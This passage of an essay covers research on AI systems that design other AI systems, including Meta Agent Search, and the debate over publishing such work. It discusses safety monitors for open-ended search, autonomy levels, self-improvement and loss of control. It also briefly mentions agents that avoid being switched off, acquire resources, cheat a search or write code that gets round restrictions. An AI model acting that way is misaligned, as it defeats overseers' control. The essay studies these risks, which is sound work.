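Another reply starts from Clune's own scenario of a sudden jump. If researchers find the last ingredient while computing power is scarce, the jump will be small. If they find it twenty years later, the jump will be larger because far more computing power will be available. Early research might therefore make the process more gradual and easier to study. This is a serious argument for small, early experiments, but a weaker one for moving a large share of research money to AI-GAs, because that would also hasten the jump.

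People also disagree about whether anyone can control the pace. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic whom Clune thanks in his essay for discussion or comments, wants AI companies to have a "brake pedal". Clark argues that rivals can cooperate on one because hostile countries stabilised parts of the nuclear arms race during the Cold War (Isidore, *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*, 2026). That precedent involved a few governments with large, visible arsenals. It may apply to training the largest models, but much less well to searches for agent designs, which anyone with paid access to a model can run.

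### Whether a warning needs a research agenda

Clune thought that making the issues public, rather than leaving them "the secret knowledge of a few experts", was a service to society. A short warning could have said that algorithms may learn to produce AGI, that progress might come suddenly, and that people should watch for systems that learn their architecture, learning algorithm and environments all at once.

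The essay contains much more than a regulator or a safety researcher needs to understand the danger. In it, Clune proposes experiments, suggests how to reward an environment generator, and gives researchers career reasons to join the field: it has few competitors, a manageable literature and less risk that someone else will publish first.

Clune mentions that his group had other ideas for rewarding the generation of interesting environments, which he couldn't share because the group was still investigating them. He gives no safety reason for withholding them, and researchers commonly keep unfinished work to themselves. Still, the omission shows that he could describe the path and its dangers without disclosing every promising idea for following it.

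On the other hand, a vague warning is easy to dismiss. Clune thought that even raising some of these possibilities was risky for his career, and machine-learning researchers were unlikely to take them seriously without a plausible mechanism. Safety researchers also need details before they can test anything. The essay reached some safety researchers, and Clune worked on a safety paper that appeared the following year.

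This defence justifies explaining the mechanism, but not Clune's appeal for recruits and money. He called safety research specific to AI-GAs essential and urged everyone in the field to take precautions, but he did not make his appeal for more AI-GA research conditional on progress in safety, as he could have.

### Why control and creativity conflict

The safety paper, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020), distinguishes three things that can differ in an open-ended search. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, which normally includes not causing harm. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue once they can learn for themselves.

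In an ordinary, directed search, researchers usually translate the ideal objective directly into an explicit incentive, and even that can go wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is often only a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something good, so there is more room for error.

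Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this by treating evolution as if someone had started it to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution's explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with that aim. Humans acquired their own incentives, such as hunger and sexual desire, which had helped their ancestors reproduce. These incentives served that purpose less well once circumstances changed, and people now overeat until they become ill and have sex using birth control.

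Most safety research treats such a gap as a fault to fix. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that much of what people value, including justice, art and intellectual life, exists because humans do not devote themselves to reproduction. An agent that stops following the incentives of the search that produced it might likewise turn out better than one that follows them, or much worse. A designer cannot predict which from the example of evolution.

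Control and creativity conflict because people use open-ended search when they can't specify the solution or the route to it. To forbid dangerous products, they have to set limits before they know what the search will find. Loose limits allow harmful surprises along with useful ones, but tight limits can block the intermediate steps that lead to useful results. In POET, a cautious rule against rough courses would have left the robots shuffling across flat ground on one knee.

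The three researchers compare this with two imaginary societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including findings that help people build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and what they may tell each other, and progress suffers badly. The researchers don't claim to know the best arrangement between these extremes.

Attempts to control living things have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process has made. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. These cases suggest that shaping one population under close supervision is easier than predicting what happens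 when a new one enters an ecosystem.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments that would put the question of control on firmer ground:

- Run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random choices. If they end up in very different places, small accidents govern the result and prediction will be hard.
- Give a search a list of things to find and a list of things it must never find, and measure how well it can do the first without the second.
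- Train robots in POET's simulation, then change the simulated physics and see whether they still behave as intended.

All three are cheap and could begin before anyone had a search that could produce AGI. Open research lets outsiders repeat the experiments and find mistakes in them, which is a better argument for it than inevitability. The paper offers few confident recommendations for making open-ended search safe.

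Rohin Shah, who summarized the paper in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, welcomed it but doubted that open-ended search raised new kinds of problems. He thought the problems would differ in difficulty, and he expected the necessary safety work to look much like the work for AGI built through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. He was especially interested in how an environment shapes the agents that develop in it, for example what it must contain for them to become risk-averse.

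If Shah is right, safety research on other systems will also help here, and the field needs fewer special methods than Clune supposed. But a difference in difficulty is enough to justify Clune's concern. If search reaches AGI sooner and is also harder to make safe, researchers will have less time to do more safety work.

### A formal argument about unpredictability

Five years later, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, tried to show that such systems are unpredictable by definition. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of outputs. Let A<sub>t</sub> be the output at time t, and M<sub>t</sub> the observer's model of the system after seeing everything up to t. The loss L measures how badly the model predicts an output. The system is novel if, for every pair of times t < t′, there is a later time t* such that

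$$\mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_{t'})] < \mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_{t^*})].$$

An observer who stops learning will always meet a later output from the system that is harder to predict. The system must also be learnable: an observer who has seen more of its history predicts future outputs better. Random noise is not learnable in this sense. Sheth and colleagues conclude that people who start such a system can't foresee what it will eventually produce, and so can't foresee whether it will be safe.

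The last step doesn't follow from the definition, because people can often predict that an output will have a certain property without predicting the output itself. A weak chess player can't guess a grandmaster's next move but can be sure it will be legal. POET's courses may become ever harder to predict, but none will be a recipe for a virus, because POET can only vary hills, gaps and stumps. Unpredictability is dangerous when the possible outputs include dangerous ones and nothing reliably keeps them out. A search over arbitrary computer programs meets both conditions if the programs can act outside a closed test environment.

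Learnability also offers some hope, because an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting. This supports the paper's advice to monitor a search continuously and not rely on a safety test at the start. Sheth and colleagues suggest having lightweight automatic monitors check every output and pass doubtful ones to people or stronger models. They also suggest limiting how complex each new output can be and how much it can differ from earlier ones, so that people can keep up.

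These limits involve a trade-off that Sheth and colleagues call an "impossible triangle", in which a system can't have speed, novelty and safety all in full. They say people should accept slower or less adventurous exploration in drug discovery, but can take more risk in games and art. The triangle is a plausible rule of thumb, but they don't prove it or measure how much a given safeguard slows a system down, which would matter a great deal to a laboratory in a race.

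They also mention three opposing views. One is that heavy safeguards would stifle a young field. Another is that present systems are too weak to do much harm, so safety work can wait until the danger is concrete. Waiting would be sensible if danger grew gradually and visibly, but it would fail in the sudden jump Clune describes. The third is that open-ended systems are uncontrollable by nature and safeguards are futile, which, if true, would be a reason not to build powerful ones.

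### Whether to build such agents at all

Bengio and colleagues would prefer to separate intelligence from agency. An agent pursues goals in the world, and people don't yet know how to specify goals that are safe for a very capable agent to pursue. Nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. An agent may also learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but leads it to behave differently in new circumstances. A more capable agent can do more damage in either case.

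Their alternative, Scientist AI, would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that account for the evidence, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Human scientists could use it to design experiments. It could also estimate the risk that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. To keep its forecasts from influencing events, it could make them for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would make such a system safer, because it would bring the system closer to the single correct solution to its training.

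Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could turn the model they propose into an agent. A person could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program, which would be a simple harness, could run this loop automatically, and a search for agent designs could then improve the program. So a safe model isn't enough if anyone can put it in a harness, and they accept that their proposal also needs security measures and laws.

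A harder objection is that agents are more useful than systems that aren't agents. Companies will pay for a system that does the work, and governments will want one that acts faster than an enemy's. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition favours agents and say that only global coordination can solve the problem. They hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of AI's benefits without agents. Whether that happens depends on how large those benefits are, which won't be clear until someone builds the system.

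In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose building agents that can write and run new code, the highest of the five levels of autonomy they describe. At the first level, a model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At the second it chooses between branches of the program, at the third it selects tools, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. Developers control which code an agent can use at these four levels, so they can, for example, prevent it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth, the agent may write code that gets round such a restriction.

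Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people should not give AI agents full autonomy and should keep the ability to overrule them. They recall that in 1980 American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only by comparing different warning systems.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the case for full autonomy. Its supporters say that autonomous agents could help people understand human intelligence and make up for human error. They also say that AGI, which some of them expect to be autonomous by nature, could help with hunger and climate change and bring large economic gains. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over any AGI they build. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that full autonomy has no benefits of its own. An agent that must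 wait for human approval is slower, and in some tasks the delay would be a serious drawback.

Automated search is also hard to place in Mitchell and colleagues' classification. A meta agent that writes and runs other agents seems to belong at the top level of autonomy. But they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and a meta agent in a sealed test environment, with a fixed budget and a fixed set of questions, works within constraints. Its safety depends more on what the code can access than on who wrote it. An agent that writes no code but controls a bank account can do more harm than a code-writing agent in a secure container.

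In *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Anthony Aguirre calls fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", because AI works much faster than people and the process accelerates as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic, quoted in Mint's *AI needs brake pedal* (2026), says that AI that builds its own successors could transform medicine, technology and the economy for the better, though it could also lead to a loss of control. Both sides expect very large effects but differ over whether people can keep control as those effects arrive, and neither argument settles that question.

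Someone who takes these objections seriously could still search for agent designs. Bengio and colleagues list ways to make an agent less dangerous by giving it narrow knowledge, few possible actions and a short planning horizon, and having a separate system check its proposed actions. A researcher can build the first three limits into the search space and apply the check before any design runs. The search would then miss some designs that work better, and a competitor who left out the restrictions might find them.

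## Two decisions to hold research back: MIRI in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019

In the months before Clune published his essay and asked others to act on its argument, two organisations chose to hold research back. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that studies how to keep smarter-than-human AI safe, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its results to itself. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. Neither case involved a search for agent designs, but both are useful here because the organisations explained their reasons in detail, which people who hold research back seldom do.

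### Why MIRI made secrecy the default

MIRI's *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018) describes a policy of keeping results inside the institute unless someone decides to release them, usually because they expect a specific benefit for safety. Most research groups publish by default.

The policy covered most of MIRI's work, including a programme begun the year before. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, described the programme only in outline. His colleagues were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, which works on almost any problem but produces neural networks that people struggle to understand. They wanted a method that was as widely applicable but produced systems people could understand and direct, even if it was slower.

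Soares wanted secrecy mainly because it is hard to predict whether a new idea about safety will also make AI more powerful. His example of a safe idea is interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number to show how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, so its inventor could safely tell everyone about it. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered the methods that can. Soares thought MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but that they might hasten AGI if they were like probability theory. Finding out which could take years, so he favoured delay, possibly a very long one.

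Soares also thought that secrecy helped researchers think. Those who expected to publish were avoiding any idea that might be dangerous, and such ideas could well include the ones they needed. At MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, participants reported thinking more freely. Finally, explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time, and Soares doubted that outsiders gained much from them. Most physicists, for example, could skip Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn them into a few equations.

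The argument from unpredictable side effects is the strongest of these, and it applies even more strongly to automated search. MIRI feared that its safety work might increase capabilities, whereas a search for better agents is meant to increase them. The argument about free thinking is weaker because it justifies keeping an idea private only while researchers are still developing it, and the only evidence for it is reports from MIRI's own staff.

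### What the policy cost

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, because fewer outsiders could try working with its researchers. It would get less feedback, donors would have less to judge it by, and keeping secrets would create social and administrative burdens. Researchers elsewhere who cared about the same problems would lose a collaborator. He also conceded that releasing a result late leaves others less time to build on it, and that someone may waste effort rediscovering it in the meantime.

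MIRI could accept these drawbacks because it had enough money and had decided to leave persuasion to others. A doctoral student who needs publications to get a job couldn't adopt the same policy.

The lack of outside criticism was probably the most serious drawback. In December 2020, MIRI announced that the programme had made less progress than it had hoped and that it was scaling the work down. By 2024 it had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Because MIRI published so little of its work on the programme, outsiders can't tell whether the problem was too hard, the approach was poor, or a critic could have spotted the trouble in the first year. They also can't tell whether there was anything dangerous to withhold. AI has since advanced mainly by scaling up gradient descent, which makes it less likely that MIRI's alternative would have affected the pace of progress.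 Soares had anticipated this. He wrote that if deep learning was already close to AGI, a new theory would have little time to influence capabilities, but that he didn't want a policy that was safe only in that case.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four ways people might misuse such a model: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released a technical paper and a much smaller model. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

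In May it adopted a staged release, with a larger model at each step.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the released model | What OpenAI reported at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) | Some other groups could already reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train something about as capable as this version |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
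| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, and others had released larger models |

Between releases, OpenAI had outsiders study the larger models under legal agreements. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72, and the full model 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The best argument for staged release is that measurements on a weaker model informed the decision about a stronger one.

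Other findings were less reassuring. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but it had written in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. To see why 95% is too low, suppose that one in a hundred articles on a website is machine-written and that the detector is wrong about 5% of articles of either kind. Out of 10,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so about five in six flagged articles would be real.

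OpenAI did not yet have a reliable defence when it released the full model. It went ahead because it had seen very little misuse, because withholding the model no longer protected much, and partly because completing the plan would provide a complete test case.

### What the replications and the critics showed

*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reproduction of GPT-2. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students adapted code from Grover, a fake-news generator that other researchers had built to study how to detect fake news. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. They published it before OpenAI published its own, arguing that plenty of others could do the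 same and that such models were the best tools for recognising generated text.

Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, also trained a copy of GPT-2 and meant to publish it, but changed his mind after discussions with other researchers, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* recounts. His copy turned out to be poor. On one of the three text-prediction tests he reports in *Addendum*, it scored 109.47 and GPT-2 scored 8.63, where lower is better, although he had used at least as much hardware. He still kept the model private, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one.

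Leahy's failure suggests that withholding details can slow people down. He had OpenAI's paper but not all of its settings, and small differences in training ruined the result. Withholding the details of a search for agent designs would slow people down less, because the program is short and the model inside it has already been trained.

Many academics thought OpenAI had overreacted. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote the day after the announcement that researchers in the field had responded mostly negatively. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity, according to Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, took no position on whether to withhold the model but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers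 without backing up its claims. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* noted that outsiders couldn't fully verify the results.

Hugh Zhang, then at Stanford, made the most developed case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He distinguishes destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as edited photographs. Knowing about a virus doesn't protect anyone from it, so restricting access may be the only option. But a deception loses much of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered, whereas everyone now knows about Photoshop. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

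A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. Public awareness also has a drawback that Zhang does not address: people who learn to distrust what they read may distrust true reports too.

The scarcity of misuse doesn't settle who was right, because there would have been little misuse whether GPT-2 was harmless or caution gave people time to prepare. OpenAI had watched public forums and found some talk of misuse but nobody capable of much, and it acknowledged that it couldn't see what governments or organised criminals were doing. Jack Clark, who worked on the release, wrote five years later that it is hard to foresee which risks will materialise and how severe they will be. He called it a big problem to justify present policies by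 imagined future risks (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, 2024). By then, retraining the smallest GPT-2 took 90 minutes and $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

GPT-2 has another limitation as a precedent for research that might hasten AGI. OpenAI withheld the weights, which a spammer would want, but published the idea on the first day, which was the valuable part for a competitor trying to build AGI. It announced that a larger model trained only to predict words had picked up translation, summarising and question answering, and that more data and computing power should improve it further. OpenAI itself wrote that nobody could control research of this kind without slowing AI as a whole. MIRI withheld the ideas themselves, so its decision is closer to the one facing someone who has invented a better way to search for agents.

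### When any one of ten groups can publish

The Brown students and Leahy had much the same information and made opposite decisions, and the students' decision was enough to make a model public. The unilateralist's curse arises in such situations, and it also bears on Clune's decision to publish. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) that it arises even if everyone involved is acting for the common good. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) begins with the related "winner's curse" at auctions, where the item goes to whoever valued it most highly, who has therefore often paid too much.

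Suppose that publishing a certain method would be harmful, that ten groups have it, and that each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as beneficial. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%.$$

Each group judges correctly nine times out of ten, but the method probably still becomes public. Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone. For example, the groups could vote, or each could defer to what most of the others think. The table shows how the result depends on the rule the groups follow. Its last column covers the opposite case, in which publication would be beneficial and each group has a 10% chance of misjudging it as harmful.

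| Rule | Chance that a harmful method comes out | Chance that a beneficial method stays secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one group may publish | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Six of the ten must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten must agree | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

Giving every group a veto reverses the curse, because one group's mistake can then block research that is safe to publish. A majority vote makes both mistakes rare, but this depends on the groups making independent errors. If all ten have read the same papers and share the same blind spot, they will make the same mistake and a vote won't help. Groups that gain fame or funding from publishing may also misjudge the harm much more than 10% of the time.

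*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against the principle and stresses that Bostrom and his co-authors concede history doesn't clearly support it. People who defied the consensus have done much good. This is a strong objection for most inventions, but that history, like technology's good record in general, is a poor guide to a method that might bring AGI before anyone can control it.

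Voting is also difficult for a method that raises general capability. To ask nine other groups to vote, the inventor has to tell them the method or at least hint at it. OpenAI couldn't even find out how far most of the other replications of GPT-2 had got. And a group that votes against publication can still use the method privately. Google DeepMind, for instance, withheld the code of its later system AlphaEvolve but could go on running it. A rule about publication controls who has a method, so people who worry that AGI will arrive too soon would also need a rule about using the method.

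### Who gains from a general method

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, examined when publication does more to help people prevent harm than to help people cause it. They argued that AI researchers had borrowed their views on openness from computer security, where openness works unusually well. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so publishing it adds little risk.

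In other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace each building's whole lock system. Instructions for enriching uranium help a country make a bomb but don't help its neighbours build shelters. Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse is closer to these cases than to software flaws, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals once faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

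Under their framework, a publication also most benefits people who can use the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. The weakest groups can't apply it, and the strongest would have found it anyway. Who falls between them depends on what the author releases. An original insight helps strong teams that had just missed it, finished code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help those who can't afford the computing.

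The insight behind a better way to search for agent designs probably matters most, because anyone with paid access to a model could use it. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest extending their analysis from attackers to people who use a technology carelessly, which could include a laboratory racing towards AGI. The remedy in such cases is to make the technology itself safer, and they suggest that researchers could delay publication until they have done so. An author can tell when a text generator has stopped producing obscenities, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a search will remain safe as the models inside it improve.

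Unlike uranium enrichment, a published search method would also help safety researchers. They could run it on a small scale, see whether it favours agents that cheat, and test ways to prevent that. Whether this outweighs the help to everyone else depends partly on how many people would do such work rather than try to improve benchmark scores, which is usually easier to publish and to sell.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common defence of publication, that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt. If ten groups all publish because each expects the others to, the method becomes public even if all ten would have preferred to keep it secret. But this rule is demanding for an author who has no influence on the others, because that author would give up the credit without protecting anybody. It makes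 more sense when groups watch one another. Hugging Face and the team behind Grover both held back larger models in 2019 after OpenAI did, so OpenAI's decision also affected the release of other groups' models.

In 2002, Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development, which holds that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. MIRI postponed decisions about what to release to keep this option open. The principle works well for results like interval arithmetic, which make systems more reliable without making them more powerful. It is harder to apply to a search method, which can be used both to help and to harm. An author could still publish the protective parts first, such as a sealed environment for running untested agents, a monitor that catches cheating, or the safer agents that a search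 has found.

In a 2017 paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom wrote that openness would probably do good in the near term by spreading useful technology faster. He was less sure about the period just before very powerful AI. A developer with a year's lead can use some of that time to work on safety, but nobody has a lead if everyone shares their methods. Secrecy can also intensify a race, since rivals may think the other side is further ahead than it is.

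A company may have commercial reasons for openness as well. In an October 2022 email, which Willison (2026) quotes from a court case, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. If he was right, a release can sometimes slow competitors down, even though it also gives them a free model.

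### Advice to authors

After GPT-2, OpenAI recommended that researchers develop frameworks for weighing benefits against risks, share unreleased models with outside testers, and tell other laboratories what they were working on. Later papers addressed weaknesses in staged release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access, because testers chosen by the developer might keep quiet about embarrassing results for fear of losing access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) stressed security. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a website before releasing the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days later.

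All of this advice was written with trained models in mind, and conferences have asked little of people who publish general methods. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors fill in a checklist about the harm their work could do. In the 2025 guidelines, the organisers asked authors to mention any direct path to a harmful application, but said they need not point out that a generic algorithm for training neural networks could help someone make deepfakes faster. By that standard, someone who invented a better search for agent designs would have to disclose little about the harm it could do.

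A neutral board could review such methods before publication, but it would have less control over them than over models. The board could let a tester use a model through a website and withdraw that access later. It could not make a reviewer forget a search method after reading a two-page description of it, and that reviewer may work for a competitor the following year.

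## Meta Agent Search: the 2024 experiment and its authors' reasons for publishing

In 2024 Clune again had to decide whether to publish, and this time he had a working method. With Shengran Hu and Cong Lu, also at the University of British Columbia, he had built Meta Agent Search, in which one AI model writes agents that run on another. They released the paper with the code, prompts and results, although they thought this kind of research might bring AGI sooner.

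### How the search works

The archive usually starts with five to seven agents that people designed. One reasons step by step, one takes a vote among several drafts, one criticises and revises its own answer, and one stages a debate between copies of the model. The program then repeats these steps 25 or 30 times:

1. The meta agent, a version of GPT-4, reads a description of the task and the whole archive with its scores. Its instructions ask for an "interestingly new" agent and encourage it to borrow ideas from academic papers, including papers in other fields.
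2. It explains its idea in words, names the agent, and writes it as a Python function that takes in a question and returns an answer.
3. It reviews its proposal twice. In the first review it asks whether the design is really new and looks for mistakes. In the second it goes through a list of common coding errors that the researchers had collected.
4. The program tests the new agent on the validation questions. GPT-3.5, a cheaper and weaker model, does the work inside the agent.
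5. If the code crashes, the meta agent reads the error message and attempts a repair, up to five times according to the appendix (the main text says three).
6. The program stores the agent in the archive with its score and margin of error, however badly it did.

The archive only grows, so the meta agent has more to read in each round. A run cost about $500 on the puzzles described below and $300 on other tasks, mostly for the GPT-3.5 calls that scored new agents.

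### Why the agents are programs

Python is Turing-complete, so with enough time and memory it can express any calculation a computer can perform. Any procedure for calling a model and using its replies can therefore be written as a Python function, so in principle the search space includes every agent design. Some earlier searches could only connect ready-made blocks, and would have missed every design that needed any other block. Hu and colleagues add that models have already been trained on a great deal of human code, and that people can read the code the search produces.

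The drawback of searching over whole programs is that the meta agent has to guess which changes will help. A reviewer of the paper, writing on the blog emptysqua.re, points out that simple mathematics can estimate this when a search adjusts the numerical strengths of connections in a graph. Thirty guesses cover almost none of an infinite space of programs, so the outcome depends heavily on what GPT-4 had already learned about designing agents. The reviewer was amused by how human the designs looked, since the meta agent had reinvented peer review, editorial boards and committees of experts.

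### The results and the doubts about them

Hu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of four kinds of question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for reading, where the score measures how much an answer overlaps with the right one. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the archive started empty.

| Task | Best hand-made agent | Best agent from the search | Best agent, starting from an empty archive |
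| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 65.9 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains in reading and mathematics are much larger than the margins of error, but the gain in science is not. The science test had only 166 questions, and each score has a margin of about 3 points either way. Hu and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 lacked enough knowledge of science, and no arrangement of calls to a model can supply a fact that it never learned. They expected this limit to matter less as models improved.

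Oddly, the search scored 14 points higher in mathematics when it started with an empty archive and had no human designs to build on. Hu and colleagues suggest that the lack of examples led the meta agent to explore more widely. Scores may also vary widely between runs of the same search, in which case a single run per task is weak evidence of what the method usually achieves.

GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 of 2024 are long superseded, and so are these tests. The scores matter now only as comparisons between designs.

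### How the best puzzle-solving agent grew

The fullest account of a search in progress comes from the experiment on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to test how well a system learns a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the system must apply the same change to a new grid. Hu and colleagues used easy puzzles with grids of at most five by five squares. The agents had to write a program that made the change, and they could test it on the examples.

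The winning agent writes five programs and keeps those that get at least one example right. It then collects comments on each from a model call prompted to give human-like feedback, and from three "experts" on efficiency, readability and simplicity. It revises every program three times, picks the best three and has a final call produce the answer.

This design built on earlier ones. Later agents tended to reuse the pattern of the round 3 agent, which wrote several drafts, refined them and combined them at the end. Varied feedback first appeared in round 5, experts who judged a single quality in round 11, and imitation of human feedback in round 12. None of these ideas scored well at first, but a later design combined them. Clune had argued in 2019 that a search should keep odd inventions that bring no immediate benefit because they may turn out useful, and Hu and colleagues present the ARC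 run as an example.

It is less clear whether the inherited parts helped. The ARC score depends only on the output grid, so the writer at emptysqua.re asks why a readability expert should help, and would like to see the experts removed one at a time. The experts' advice also reaches the model that revises the program as a jumble of words. In the code that Hu and colleagues print, the agent avoids repetition by joining all the comments, splitting them into single words and putting the words in a Python set, which has no order. The five drafts and the tests on the examples may account for most of the agent's performance.

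Hu and colleagues' top ARC agent scored 13.7%, against 8.0% for the best hand-made agent. They picked their top agents by accuracy on the test questions themselves, which favours lucky designs. Each agent answered 60 questions five times. If all 25 designs had a true accuracy of 8% and the 300 answers were independent, the scores would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The luckiest of the 25 would then score about 11% on average, so luck could account for roughly half of the gain.

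### Designs on other models and tasks

Running the same agents on other models is a fairer check, because a design that scored well with GPT-3.5 by luck would have to score well again, though on the same puzzles.

| Model inside the agent | Best hand-made agent | First on GPT-3.5 | Second on GPT-3.5 | Third on GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.0% | 13.7% | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.3% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 9.7% |
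| GPT-4 | 23.0% | 30.0% | 32.3% | 37.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.3% | 38.7% | 39.7% | 48.3% |

Hu and colleagues write that the agents found by the search consistently beat the hand-made ones. That is true of the agent in the last column, which came first on all three new models. But the agent that had come first on GPT-3.5 did worse than the best hand-made agent on both Claude models. So at least one design carried over well, but the ranking on GPT-3.5 was a poor predictor of which one would.

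The best mathematics agent also did well on other mathematics tests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, it scored 69.5%, while the best hand-made agent scored 43.6%. On two easier sets it led by about 3 points. Outside mathematics, it beat the hand-made agents by 4.6 points in reading comprehension but was 3 points behind the best of them in science.

The gap on GSM8K is large partly because the simple agents used for comparison scored poorly. Step-by-step reasoning with GPT-3.5 scored 34.9%, whereas Google's older PaLM-540B had reached 56.5% with one attempt per problem when its prompt included worked examples. Hu and colleagues gave no worked examples on these tests and required answers in a strict format, which may have lowered the simple agents' scores. A person might have closed much of the gap by spending an afternoon improving the prompts.

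### Whether the archive helps

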